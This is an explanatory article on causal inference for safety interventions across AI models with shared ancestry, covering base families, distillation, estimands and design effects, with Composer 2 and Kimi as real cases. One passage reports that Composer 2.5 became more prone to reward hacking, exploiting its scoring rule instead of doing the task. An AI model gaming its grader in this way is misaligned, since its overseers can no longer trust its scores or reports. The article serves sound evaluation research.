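# Estimating the effect of a training or safety intervention across AI developers whose models share ancestry

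## How models from different developers come to be related

An *intervention* is a deliberate change in how a developer trains or safeguards a model, meant to make the model safer or more useful. Researchers, regulators and customers want to know whether such changes work. An intervention's effect is the change it causes in a measured outcome, such as the share of dangerous requests the model refuses. A common way to estimate the effect is to gather models from many developers, sort them by whether their developers used the intervention, and compare the averages. This treats each model as a separate case, much as a drug trial treats each patient. But developers build on each other's models, train on each other's outputs and copy each other's methods. A model's *lineage* is everything it inherits in these ways, and models with a common lineage tend to succeed and fail together.

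In an invented example, twelve developers each publish one model, and six of them used a certain safety training. A tester gives all twelve models the same dangerous requests. The models with the safety training refuse 81 percent on average, and the others refuse 73 percent. Did the safety training cause the difference?

### Training, scores and standard errors

A language model consists mostly of *weights*, usually billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. Training means adjusting these weights. In *pretraining*, the long first stage, a developer uses an enormous amount of text to adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next word, or piece of a word. The result is the *base model*. It has learned a great deal from the text but hasn't been trained to respond in any particular way. It may well follow a question with more questions, because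 lists of questions are common on the web.

*Post-training* is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that people, or another model, rated higher in a pair. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most safety training happens during post-training, because a developer can write examples of good refusals or reward them. The examples and grades can also come from another model. *Distillation* is training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*.

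A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. The refusal rates above are scores of this kind. Any such score would be a little different with other tasks or other models, and the *standard error* measures how much it would typically vary. For a single model that refuses 80 percent of 400 requests, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. More requests would shrink the standard error, but the twelve models would still differ from one another for many reasons besides safety training.

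To allow for those differences, the tester looks at the spread between models. Say the six models with the safety training refuse 82, 84, 85, 85, 78 and 72 percent, and the six without it 82, 76, 71, 71, 70 and 68 percent. The variance in each group (the squared distances from the group's average, added up and divided by five) is 26.4. The standard error of the gap between the two averages is then

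√(26.4/6 + 26.4/6) ≈ 3.0 points.

The observed gap of 8 points is about 2.7 standard errors. With groups this small, the conventional threshold for statistical significance is about 2.2, so the safety training appears to have had a statistically significant effect. But each six in the formula stands for six independent models. Independence means that knowing one model scored above its group's average doesn't help predict the next model's score. Whether that is a fair assumption depends on where the models came from.

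### Descent by weights

Models are most directly related when one developer publishes a model's weights and another continues training from them. The new model starts as an exact copy and keeps whatever knowledge, gaps and tendencies the further training does not change. If the second developer starts from a version that the first had already post-trained, the new model also keeps some of the effects of the first developer's safety training, or of the lack of it. All models whose weights descend from the same base model form a *base family*.

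Outsiders do not always know when a developer has built its model on another developer's. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding software, launched a model called Composer 2 without naming the model underneath. Within hours a developer known as Fynn posted an internal identifier from the service's responses that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. Cursor confirmed this, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Nothing suggests that the use was illicit, and Moonshot publicly welcomed it and described an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models.

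*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a network of 1.04 trillion parameters. The team chose this base after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, keeping track of a program's state, and predicting Cursor's own code. They then continued pretraining it on mostly code data, did a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

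Cursor's Lee Robinson said that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing behind the finished model, whose benchmark scores differ a good deal from those of the unmodified Kimi. For the successor, Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, Cursor put its own share at 85 percent, as reported in The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. These figures measure the effort that went into training, not how much the model's behavior changed. Training on coding may barely change how the model responds to a question about poisons, so two models can differ widely in programming and still refuse nearly the same requests.

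The hidden base also makes it harder to credit a gain to a method. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's in-house benchmark, against 44.2 for the previous Composer. Some of that 17-point gain may have come from the base model, though a reader of the launch announcement would naturally have credited all of it to Cursor's training.

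*Model merging* also passes on weights, but from two or more parents. In the simplest version, a developer averages the weights of two parents, so that each new weight is αa + (1 − α)b, where a and b are the parents' corresponding weights and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix. The parents need the same architecture, and merging works best when they descend from the same base, because otherwise weights in the same position may have quite different functions in the two networks. Merging takes little or no further training, so the effect of a safety intervention on one parent can carry over, in weaker form, to a model whose developer never applied it. Because a merged model can descend from two branches, a lineage need not be a tree.

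### Distillation

Distillation needs no access to the teacher's weights. The student's developer sends the teacher prompts, collects the answers and trains on them, and the two networks may have different sizes and architectures. The student acquires the teacher's ways of reasoning, style and mistakes, and sometimes traits that the student's developer did not intend to copy. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling another developer's model is contentious.

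The most detailed public claims of that sort come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with the companies it accuses. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers allegedly targeted mainly coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained that way learns the teacher's judgement of what makes a good answer, even where it never copies the teacher's text. Anthropic also claimed that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's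 release, which would give a single student several teachers.

These remain a competitor's claims. Anthropic said that it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners, but outsiders cannot check that evidence. The company also used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. CNN asked all three developers for comment, and *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) carried no reply from them. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit at that point and that many commentators had little sympathy, given the company's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors over downloaded books. The settlement is a fair reason to question Anthropic's standing to complain, but it has no bearing on whether the exchanges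 took place.

The accusations have since grown. In June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, of generating 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as reported in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September Anthropic was describing campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Alibaba's two periods overlap, so adding its totals would count some exchanges twice. Two days before that publication, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert naming six Chinese companies, including the three from February, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o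 Claude sem autorização* (2026). The alert makes the general charge harder to dismiss as one company's grievance, though the American government is not neutral in a contest with China.

Even accurate counts of exchanges are of little statistical use, because an exchange may be one line or a long coding session, developers discard much of what they collect, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the student model's behaviour changed. Anthropic linked the Alibaba material to Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but in February it had not specified which Kimi models, if any, were trained on Claude's outputs. It is therefore unclear whether Composer 2 has Claude in its ancestry through Kimi, and Cursor itself might not be able to tell.

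Anthropic also says that students gain general reasoning ability beyond the topics of the transcripts, while Claude's safeguards do not transfer. If so, a teacher and its student could be closely related on a mathematics benchmark but barely related on a refusal benchmark, and it would be hard to summarize their relatedness in a single number.

### Shared data, copied recipes and people

Developers who have never used each other's models can still have trained on the same text. Most pretraining draws on the public web, and public collections of example answers and preference judgements are a shared source for post-training. Shared data give models some of the same knowledge and errors, and can also distort benchmark scores. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs to fix, draws its tasks from public code repositories, which developers also use for training. The Cursor Research Team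 noted that OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after finding that frontier models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory. When models from several companies have memorised the same answers, their scores rise together for reasons unrelated to any intervention.

Post-training data also circulate through less public channels. Anthropic alleged that some resellers of access to Claude record their customers' conversations and sell the transcripts, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from outside vendors. Two developers that buy from the same vendor could then train on the same data from the same teacher model without any contact with each other.

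A *recipe* is the set of data, steps and settings that a developer uses to train a model. Copying one passes on a method and its side effects, without any of the original model's knowledge. Composer 2's developers, for example, credited the methods they borrowed. For reinforcement learning they used a variant of a published method called GRPO, in which the model tries each task several times and is rewarded for attempts that beat the group's average. Following an earlier paper, they removed a length adjustment that biases the result. From other published work they took the idea of updating the model's weights while an attempt is still running. They also tried discarding attempts that ran too long, a step on which earlier papers disagreed, but left it out after seeing no benefit at small scale. So recipes are rarely copied exactly, and developers who report using the same method can differ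 a fair amount in how they trained their models.

Shared training methods can also spread faults. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that when Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it warned that training on large numbers of synthetic tasks had made the model more prone to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high grade by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. Other developers who adopt the same approach may well get the same fault, even if their models' weights are unrelated.

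Much know-how moves between developers without being published, when people change jobs or companies work together. Cursor has helped train the Grok models of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which agreed to buy Cursor in June 2026 and completed the purchase in August, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This route is the hardest to document, because an engineer's memory of which settings worked leaves no trace in a model's files.

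### Why the developer's name is a poor guide

One developer's models can have different ancestries, as Cursor's do, so counting developers isn't enough. Composer 2 and 2.5 descend from Moonshot's Kimi. To study its training recipe, Cursor also applied the first part of it to a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba, using three different amounts of compute, and then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. Cursor is also training a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceX. These models involve three sets of weights, none of which is known to descend from another. Treating all of Cursor's models as one case would ignore the differences between them and miss the most important relation for Composer 2, which is to Moonshot's models.

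The opposite error, counting one base model as many cases because many companies sell products built on it, is probably more common. A popular open model can have thousands of published descendants. Companies that choose from the same short list for the same reasons will often choose the same base. Mint reported that two committees of the US House of Representatives found American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models for their price, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and that no American open model competed at that price and quality. Some companies will later switch to another base, which can completely change the ancestry of the products they sell under the same company name. Cursor, for example, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

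Sometimes the name may not even identify the model that answered. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and displayed Claude's replies as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar to selected users of outside coding tools. If so, a researcher who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service during those days may have recorded some of Claude's behaviour as Kimi's. Running a downloaded copy of the weights avoids this problem.

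Public documentation only partly shows how models are related. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor has published its training recipe and acknowledged its base model, but has not disclosed the additional training data for Composer 2.5. It is easiest to establish which weights a model inherited, and much harder to establish what data it was trained on or whether it was distilled from another model.

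Now suppose the tester in the invented example finds out which base model each of the twelve developers used. Together they used three: P, Q and R.

| Base model | Refusal rates with the safety training (%) | Refusal rates without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 82, 84, 85, 85 | 82 |
| Q | 72 | 68, 70, 71, 71 |
| R | 78 | 76 |

Within every base family, the same scores put the models with the safety training ahead by 2 points on average, compared with 8 in the simple comparison. Models built on P refuse a lot with or without the training, and four of the six developers who used the training happened to build on P.

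A table like this one can conceal three separate problems. The first is *redundancy*. Models that share a lineage partly repeat one another, so twelve of them can provide much less information than twelve independent models. The second is *confounding*, which arises when ancestry influences both which developers adopt an intervention and how their models score. The estimated effect of the intervention then includes the effect of the base model. The third is *spillover*, in which one developer's intervention reaches another developer's model through weights, outputs, data or recipes, so some of the models in the "without" column have had some exposure to it.

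## What "the effect of an intervention" means when models are related

In the invented example, safety training appeared to raise refusal rates by 8 points in one comparison and 2 in the other. To decide which figure is closer to the truth, a researcher first has to define the quantity being estimated, which statisticians call the *estimand*. "The effect of the safety training" could refer to several estimands, and their values can differ greatly when models are related.

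### Two possible outcomes for each model

Imagine a developer that is about to post-train model i. Write Yᵢ(1) for the score the finished model would get if the developer used the intervention, and Yᵢ(0) for the score it would get if the developer left the intervention out and kept everything else the same. These are the model's *potential outcomes*, and the effect of the intervention on model i is

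Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

As in medicine, a model that had the intervention is called *treated* and one that did not is called *untreated*. The outcome from here on is *harmful compliance*, the percentage of dangerous requests that a model helps with, so an intervention that works has a negative effect. If a model would help with 12 percent of the requests after safety training and 20 percent without it, the effect is −8 percentage points.

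Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He credited the basic framework to Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Holland described two ways around the problem. The statistical solution estimates an average over a population instead of the effect on a single unit, using some units to learn about Y(1) and others to learn about Y(0). What he called the scientific solution relies on sameness. For example, if laboratory equipment behaves today as it did yesterday, yesterday's reading can replace one that wasn't taken today.

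The scientific solution suits models unusually well. Nobody can copy a patient, but a developer can copy a *checkpoint*, a saved set of a model's weights, and train one copy with the intervention and the other without it. Chance still plays some part, since training depends on things like the order of the examples. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, therefore define the effect as a difference between averages. For a training recipe ψ and a change a to that recipe,

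τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome of the unmodified recipe, and E is the average over whatever variation remains. They count every controllable choice as part of the recipe, including the random seeds. Someone who wants to know how the intervention would do on a fresh run should average over seeds too. At the scale of the largest models this experiment costs too much to run, which is why researchers fall back on comparing models that other people have already trained.

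Estimating an effect also requires specifying what the developer would have done without the intervention. Imbens and Rubin, in *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences*, discuss the claim that a woman got a good job because she went to college. Without college, she might have joined the military or an artists' colony. Similarly, a developer that skips safety training might release its model sooner, or it might spend the same computing on coding exercises, which could weaken some of the model's existing refusals. The effect relative to an early release may well differ from the effect relative to more coding.

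### What the notation takes for granted

Writing Yᵢ(1) as a single number assumes that the treatment of other models does not affect model i's outcome, and that the treatment has only one version. Rubin combined these two conditions in 1980 into the *stable unit treatment value assumption* (SUTVA).

*Interference* occurs when one model's outcome depends on whether other models were treated. Imbens and Rubin illustrate it with two people who have headaches in the same room, where one person's complaining prolongs the other's headache. Whether you take an aspirin then affects my headache, so I have four potential outcomes instead of two, and six pairs of them to compare. With twelve models, each either treated or untreated, every model would have 2¹² = 4,096 potential outcomes. Most would presumably be equal, but we can't assume they all are if developers train on one another's outputs. Hernán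 and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, conclude that under interference a causal question has to specify how the others were treated. For example, we could ask about the effect of the training on a student model when its teacher also had the training.

Some statisticians think this is overcautious. The blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026) endorses Spiegelman's view that SUTVA is "mostly not necessary", because researchers can now model spillovers directly and because the assumption treats outcomes as fixed when they are partly random. The randomness objection does not apply to Imbens and Rubin's version, which allows random potential outcomes. The spillover point is fair, but the post also describes untangling spillovers as an ill-posed problem that needs reasonable prior assumptions, and with a dozen models the estimates would depend mostly on those assumptions.

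The condition that there is only one version of a treatment fails when one label covers several treatments. For example, "aspirin" covers both a fresh tablet and an old one that has lost its strength. Hernán and Robins give the example of a heart transplant that a patient would survive with one surgeon but not with another. In such cases, "the outcome under treatment" has no definite value until someone specifies the version. Having several versions does no harm if they all lead to the same outcome, a condition known as *treatment variation irrelevance*. Hernán and Robins point out that researchers studying exercise don't need to specify whether people run clockwise or counterclockwise around the park. Experts judge which details matter using the knowledge they have, and they can be wrong.

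The best-known dispute over vague treatments concerns obesity. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, argued that the causal question in studies of obesity and mortality is not well defined, because exercise, diet and surgery can bring someone to the same weight but affect survival differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that if states such as obesity or high blood pressure no longer count as causes, epidemiologists lose an approach that has served them well.

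The strict view is easier to accept for language models because safety training is something developers did on particular days with particular data, and they could describe it. "Being well aligned", by contrast, is a state that, much like obesity, can be reached by many routes. The main difficulty is that developers don't publish the details of their safety training.

### Four effects that people might want

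The effects of training choices vary between base families. König and colleagues cite findings that changing other training settings can reverse conclusions about which data to train on. Let τ_b be the average effect of the intervention on models built from base model b.

A company that has already chosen an open base model and is deciding whether to add safety training needs the *effect on one base*, τ_b, where b is the base it chose. It can treat results from other bases as no more than hints, and if it can afford to, it can run the experiment itself on copies of the checkpoint. König and colleagues warn that testing a cheaper substitute for the full procedure, such as a short fine-tune, can change the estimand. In their example from privacy research, fine-tuning a model repeatedly on the same text makes it leak more of that text than a single pass in pretraining would.

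A standards body reviewing the models now on the market would want the *average over existing bases*,

Σ w_b τ_b,

where the weights w_b add up to 1. The choice of weights can matter more than any refinement of the statistics. Suppose safety training has these effects on three bases:

| Base model | Effect on harmful compliance (points) | Models built on it | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | −1 | 8 | 10% |
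| K | −4 | 3 | 20% |
| L | −10 | 1 | 70% |

The average effect is −2.5 points if each model counts once, −5 if each base counts once, and −7.9 if each user counts once. All three are valid. Someone worried about how much harm reaches the public should weight by users, or better still by dangerous requests. Someone who wants to know how the method behaves from different starting points should weight by bases. A plain average counts each model equally, often without anyone having decided that it should, and so gives the most weight to the base that was most popular with developers.

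An average can also hide opposite effects. In Hernán and Robins's example of twenty imaginary patients, a transplant kills six who would otherwise have lived and saves six who would otherwise have died, so its average effect is zero. Safety training could likewise have an average effect of zero if it helped on one base model and did equal harm on another.

A developer planning to build on next year's base model needs the *expected effect on a new base*, μ = E(τ_B), where B is a base drawn from whatever process produces future ones. The best estimate of μ may be the same −5 that comes from counting J, K and L once each, but it is much less certain. The three effects have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Even if a researcher knew each effect exactly, the estimate of μ would have a standard error of 4.6/√3, or about 2.6 points, and the effect on any particular new base could easily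 differ from the estimate by more than that. Testing another thousand models built on J, K and L would not reduce this uncertainty. The calculation also assumes that the next base comes from the same pool, which is doubtful because pretraining changes every year.

Lawmakers who are thinking of requiring safety training need something else again, the *effect of adoption*. They can compel a developer to adopt the training but have less control over how well the developer carries it out. Let V(1) be the version of the training that a developer would carry out after deciding to adopt it, and V(0) whatever it would do otherwise. The effect of adoption is then

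E[Y(1, V(1))] − E[Y(0, V(0))].

If a thorough version of an intervention cuts harmful compliance by 10 points, a token version cuts it by 2, and half of developers would use each, adoption cuts it by 6 points on average. *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine* (2020) distinguishes this effect, which depends on the current mix of versions, from the effect of a single version. Estimating the latter takes more information, because whatever leads a developer to choose the thorough version may also affect its models' scores. For example, a developer that chooses the thorough version because it is careful probably filters its other data too.

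The effect of adopting an intervention depends on which developers adopt it. Hernán and Robins describe two randomised trials with the same protocol and identical patients but quite different death rates, because one trial assigned its riskiest patients to experienced surgeons and the other assigned surgeons without regard to experience. If the developers that now use safety training voluntarily are the ones that apply it most carefully, their results will overstate the effect of a law that requires every developer to use it.

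### Which models count as treated

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model for medical work from a checkpoint that another company had already safety-trained, and adds no safety training of its own. Whether its model counts as treated depends on whose action the question is about, so it helps to record the two companies' actions separately. Let Y(p, o) be the model's harmful compliance, where p is 1 if the parent had the training and 0 if not, and o is 1 if the model's own developer applied it and 0 if not. Some invented values are Y(0,0) = 30, Y(1,0) = 12, Y(0,1) = 9 and Y(1,1) = 8.

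In this case, inheriting the training cuts harmful compliance by 18 points, even though the later medical fine-tuning weakened the effect. The developer's own training cuts it by 21 points if the parent was untreated, but by only 4 if the parent was treated. A tester who records only what the last developer did will count models that inherited the training as untreated. If half of the models in the untreated group inherited it, the group's average harmful compliance will be 21 instead of 30. If the treated models all came from untreated parents, the developer's training will then seem to cut harmful compliance by 12 points instead of 21.

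A customer choosing between finished models can reasonably count the medical model as treated, since the training is somewhere in its history. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) mentions a proposal to regard different starting times as versions of a treatment, and safety training followed by months of other fine-tuning would be one such version. For a developer deciding what to do next, the parent's training is part of the starting point, like the size of the network, and the model counts as untreated until the developer applies the intervention. When nobody knows whether the parent had the training, it is better to record "unknown" than "untreated".

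Distillation is harder to classify. Imbens and Rubin recall early AIDS drug trials in which patients shared their pills with others, to spare one another the risk of getting only placebos. A patient on placebo who swallowed a friend's pills was untreated according to the trial's records and treated in fact. A student model trained on the outputs of a treated teacher may be in the same position, but at an unknown dose. If the student's developer collected the teacher's refusals on purpose, it has carried out a version of safety training by another route. If it collected only answers to coding questions, perhaps nothing relevant came across. If safeguards never carry over to students, as Anthropic says of Claude's, the student's potential outcomes are the same whatever happened to the teacher, and it can stay in the untreated column. Until someone has checked, it is safer to keep such students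 in a category of their own and see how far the result moves when they change columns. (Putting a number on what passes from teacher to student requires a model of spillover.)

Some developers also use the same name for different procedures. One company's "refusal training" might be 50,000 examples written by specialists, and another's a few hundred generated by a chatbot. A researcher can argue that the difference doesn't matter, which seems unlikely here, or analyse the procedures separately, which soon leaves one or two models in each group. Imbens and Rubin suggest instead redefining the treatment as a random draw from the versions in use. That would again measure the effect of adoption. Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, propose a way to estimate differences between unrecorded versions. They report that it works in numerical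 experiments, but a dozen models would be very little data for it.

An intervention's effect can't be estimated from the data alone if no developer carried it out, however precisely it is defined. Hernán and Robins imagine a study of transplants by surgeons with at least ten previous operations, using data in which every surgeon had done between five and nine. Likewise, data from models trained on a few hundred examples are not enough on their own to estimate the effect of training on 50,000.

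Combining different procedures into one treatment variable can produce an estimate with the wrong sign. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (Caetano, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a treatment variable adds up several distinct treatments, its estimated effect can be an average that gives some of them negative weights, even with random assignment. Suppose a tester scores developers by how many safety techniques they use. Those with one technique all use refusal examples, which cut harmful compliance by 10 points. Those with two use a warning in the prompt and a filter on the training data, which cut it by 2 points each. Moving from one technique to two then appears to raise harmful compliance by 6 points, although every technique reduces it.

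### Adjusting for capability after the fact

Capable and weak models may differ in harmful compliance for reasons unrelated to safety training, which is a reason to compare models with similar scores on a general benchmark. However, those scores usually come from the finished models, so safety training may have affected them. It can lower a score, for instance, by making the model refuse harmless questions about chemistry. Holland separates variables whose values are settled before the treatment from those settled afterwards, because the treatment may have changed the later ones.

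Suppose safety training cuts harmful compliance by 10 points. Six of those points come from the model refusing more often. The other four come from the model getting worse at chemistry, which makes some of its attempts to help with dangerous requests fail. Holding the final capability score fixed removes the four points and leaves an effect of −6. A researcher may want that number, but it is a different estimand from the total effect of −10, and a reader who sees only "adjusted for capability" will probably mistake it for the total.

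Adjusting for benchmark score can also create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose safety training lowers a model's benchmark score by 5 points and leaves harmful compliance unchanged, while training on many examples of following instructions raises the score and makes a model more likely to comply with any request. If a treated and an untreated model both score 70, the treated one would have scored 75 without the safety training. It therefore probably had more instruction training, which makes it comply with more harmful requests. Among models with equal scores, the safety training then appears to increase harmful compliance. Testing only models above a leaderboard cut-off can cause the same problem, even without adjustment.

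The remedy is to adjust for a score from before the intervention, such as that of the checkpoint the developer started from. But if the checkpoint's maker had already given it safety training, its score reflects that training. Adjusting for it is then sound when estimating the effect of the new developer's training, but not when estimating the effect of having safety training anywhere in the model's history.

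### Twelve more invented models

The following data set is small enough to work through by hand. Twelve developers each built one model on base A, B or C, and six used safety training. The numbers are harmful-compliance rates in percent.

| Base model | Treated models | Untreated models |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| B | 26 | 29, 30, 31 |
| C | 17, 19 | 20, 22 |

Suppose that none of the three bases had safety training before its release, and that none of the twelve models learned from another's outputs. Suppose also, though this is a strong assumption, that developers who built on the same base would have had similar results on average if they had made the same choice about safety training.

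Every base has at least one treated and one untreated model, so the table gives some evidence about the effect on each base, although A has only one untreated model and B only one treated model. The table also gives evidence about the average effect over these three bases, weighted by bases or by models, but weighting by users would require usage figures that it doesn't include. For the expected effect on a new base, there are only three cases to learn from, however many models the table contains.

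Whether the table is relevant to the effect of adoption depends on what "treated" means. If it means only that a developer said it used safety training, the comparison is about adoption as these six developers practise it. To learn the effect of one specific procedure, a researcher would have to find out what each of the six actually did.

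## How many independent models there are: correlation and effective sample size

In the data set above, harmful-compliance rates range from 7 to 10 percent for the four models built on base A, from 26 to 31 percent for those built on B, and from 17 to 22 percent for those built on C. A researcher who had tested one model from each base could guess the other nine scores to within 5 points, so testing those nine adds little to an estimate of the average. How much precision is lost to this redundancy depends on how similar models with the same base are, and on which of them had the intervention.

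### The design effect

Suppose that n models belong to base families of m models each. A model's score is the overall average, plus a deviation that its whole family shares, plus a deviation of its own. If the family deviations have variance σ_F² and the individual ones σ_E², the total variance is σ² = σ_F² + σ_E². Two models from one family have only the family deviation in common, so the correlation between them is

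ρ = σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_E²).

This is the *intraclass correlation*. It is 0 if relatives are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical.

If the models were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/n. With related models, each of the n models also has m − 1 relatives, and each of those pairings adds a covariance of ρσ² to the variance of the total. The total therefore has variance nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ², and dividing by n² gives

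Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent models that would estimate the average equally well.

If 24 models come from six base families of four and the intraclass correlation is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is 24/3.4, or about 7 independent models. Adding more models to the same six families could never raise it above 6/0.8 = 7.5. Adding one model from a seventh, unrelated family would raise it by about one, if the researcher weighted the families suitably. The twelve invented models have an intraclass correlation of about 0.97 (ignoring treatment status), so their effective sample size is about three.

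A weak correlation can reduce the effective sample size just as much if the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to test prompts, many of which are variations on one template. With 25 prompts to a template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is again 3.4. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) studies how often chatbots recommend a particular estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker. The 20 responses to each prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

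A comparison of related models has redundancy in both its prompts and its models. Writing better prompts reduces only the error that comes from prompts. Kaur also warns that the effective sample size is an approximation for variances, and that it's a mistake to put it into an exact formula for proportions as though it were the number of cases tested.

The value of ρ is specific to one outcome and one set of models, so a researcher can't reuse a value from another benchmark. Estimating ρ from six families is possible but imprecise, because there are only six data points for estimating the between-family variance.

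### Relatives on both sides of the comparison

The figure of 7 is right for estimating an average. An effect is a difference between two averages, and shared ancestry can help when estimating that difference.

Suppose that two of the four models in every family have the intervention. A family's deviation then raises or lowers the treated average and the untreated average by the same amount, and disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Only the individual deviations remain, and they have variance σ²(1 − ρ). The variance of the difference is therefore

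σ²(1 − ρ) × (1/12 + 1/12),

which is 1 − ρ times what it would be for 24 independent models. With ρ = 0.8 the factor is 0.2, so the 24 relatives do the work of 120 strangers. Twin studies in medicine exploit the same fact.

If whole families adopt or decline the intervention together, nothing cancels and the factor is 3.4 again. Most real data will lie somewhere between these cases. Let family j contain aⱼ treated and uⱼ untreated models, out of N₁ treated and N₀ untreated models altogether. Then

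design effect = (1 − ρ) + ρD, where D = Σ (aⱼ/N₁ − uⱼ/N₀)² / (1/N₁ + 1/N₀).

D measures how unevenly adoption is spread over the families. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, worked out a formula of this kind for medical studies that run in several centres, and found that clustering can bring either a gain or a loss of power. For the 24 models, if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points:

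| Pattern of adoption | D | Design effect | Standard error of the difference (points) | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three whole families adopt, three don't | 4 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Three of four models adopt in half the families, one of four in the rest | 1 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 24 |
| Two of four models adopt in every family | 0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 120 |

In the middle row, the gain and the loss happen to cancel out, so a researcher who ignored ancestry would get the right standard error. A researcher who divided by 3.4 to be cautious would discard most of the evidence.

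Relying on this gain when planning a study is risky, though. *Update on the General Practice Optimising Structured Monitoring to Improve Clinical Outcomes* describes a diabetes trial that assigned patients to treatments within each clinic, so the design effect was 1 − ρ. The investigators still used the larger sample they would have needed if ρ were 0, because ρ is hard to estimate beforehand. That seems sensible for model studies too.

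The figure of 120 is also correct only if the intervention has the same effect in every family. Splitting the families removes differences in where they start but not in how they respond. The study still has six cases for predicting the effect on a new base model.

### How alike are models from different developers?

So far ρ has been an assumption, and so has the independence of different families. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

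Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, the pairs agreed on 60 percent of these questions on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Every pair on that leaderboard and 97.5 percent of the pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

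A regression then estimated how agreement varies with the characteristics of a pair. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. Baseline agreement for pairs that shared neither was about 40 percent, which is 27 points above chance. Shared developer and architecture therefore account for only part of the agreement. They are also imperfect measures of lineage, since two networks can have the same architecture without sharing any inherited weights.

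On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer, which added 2.2 points to the expected agreement. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the expected agreement rose from 60 to about 74 percent.

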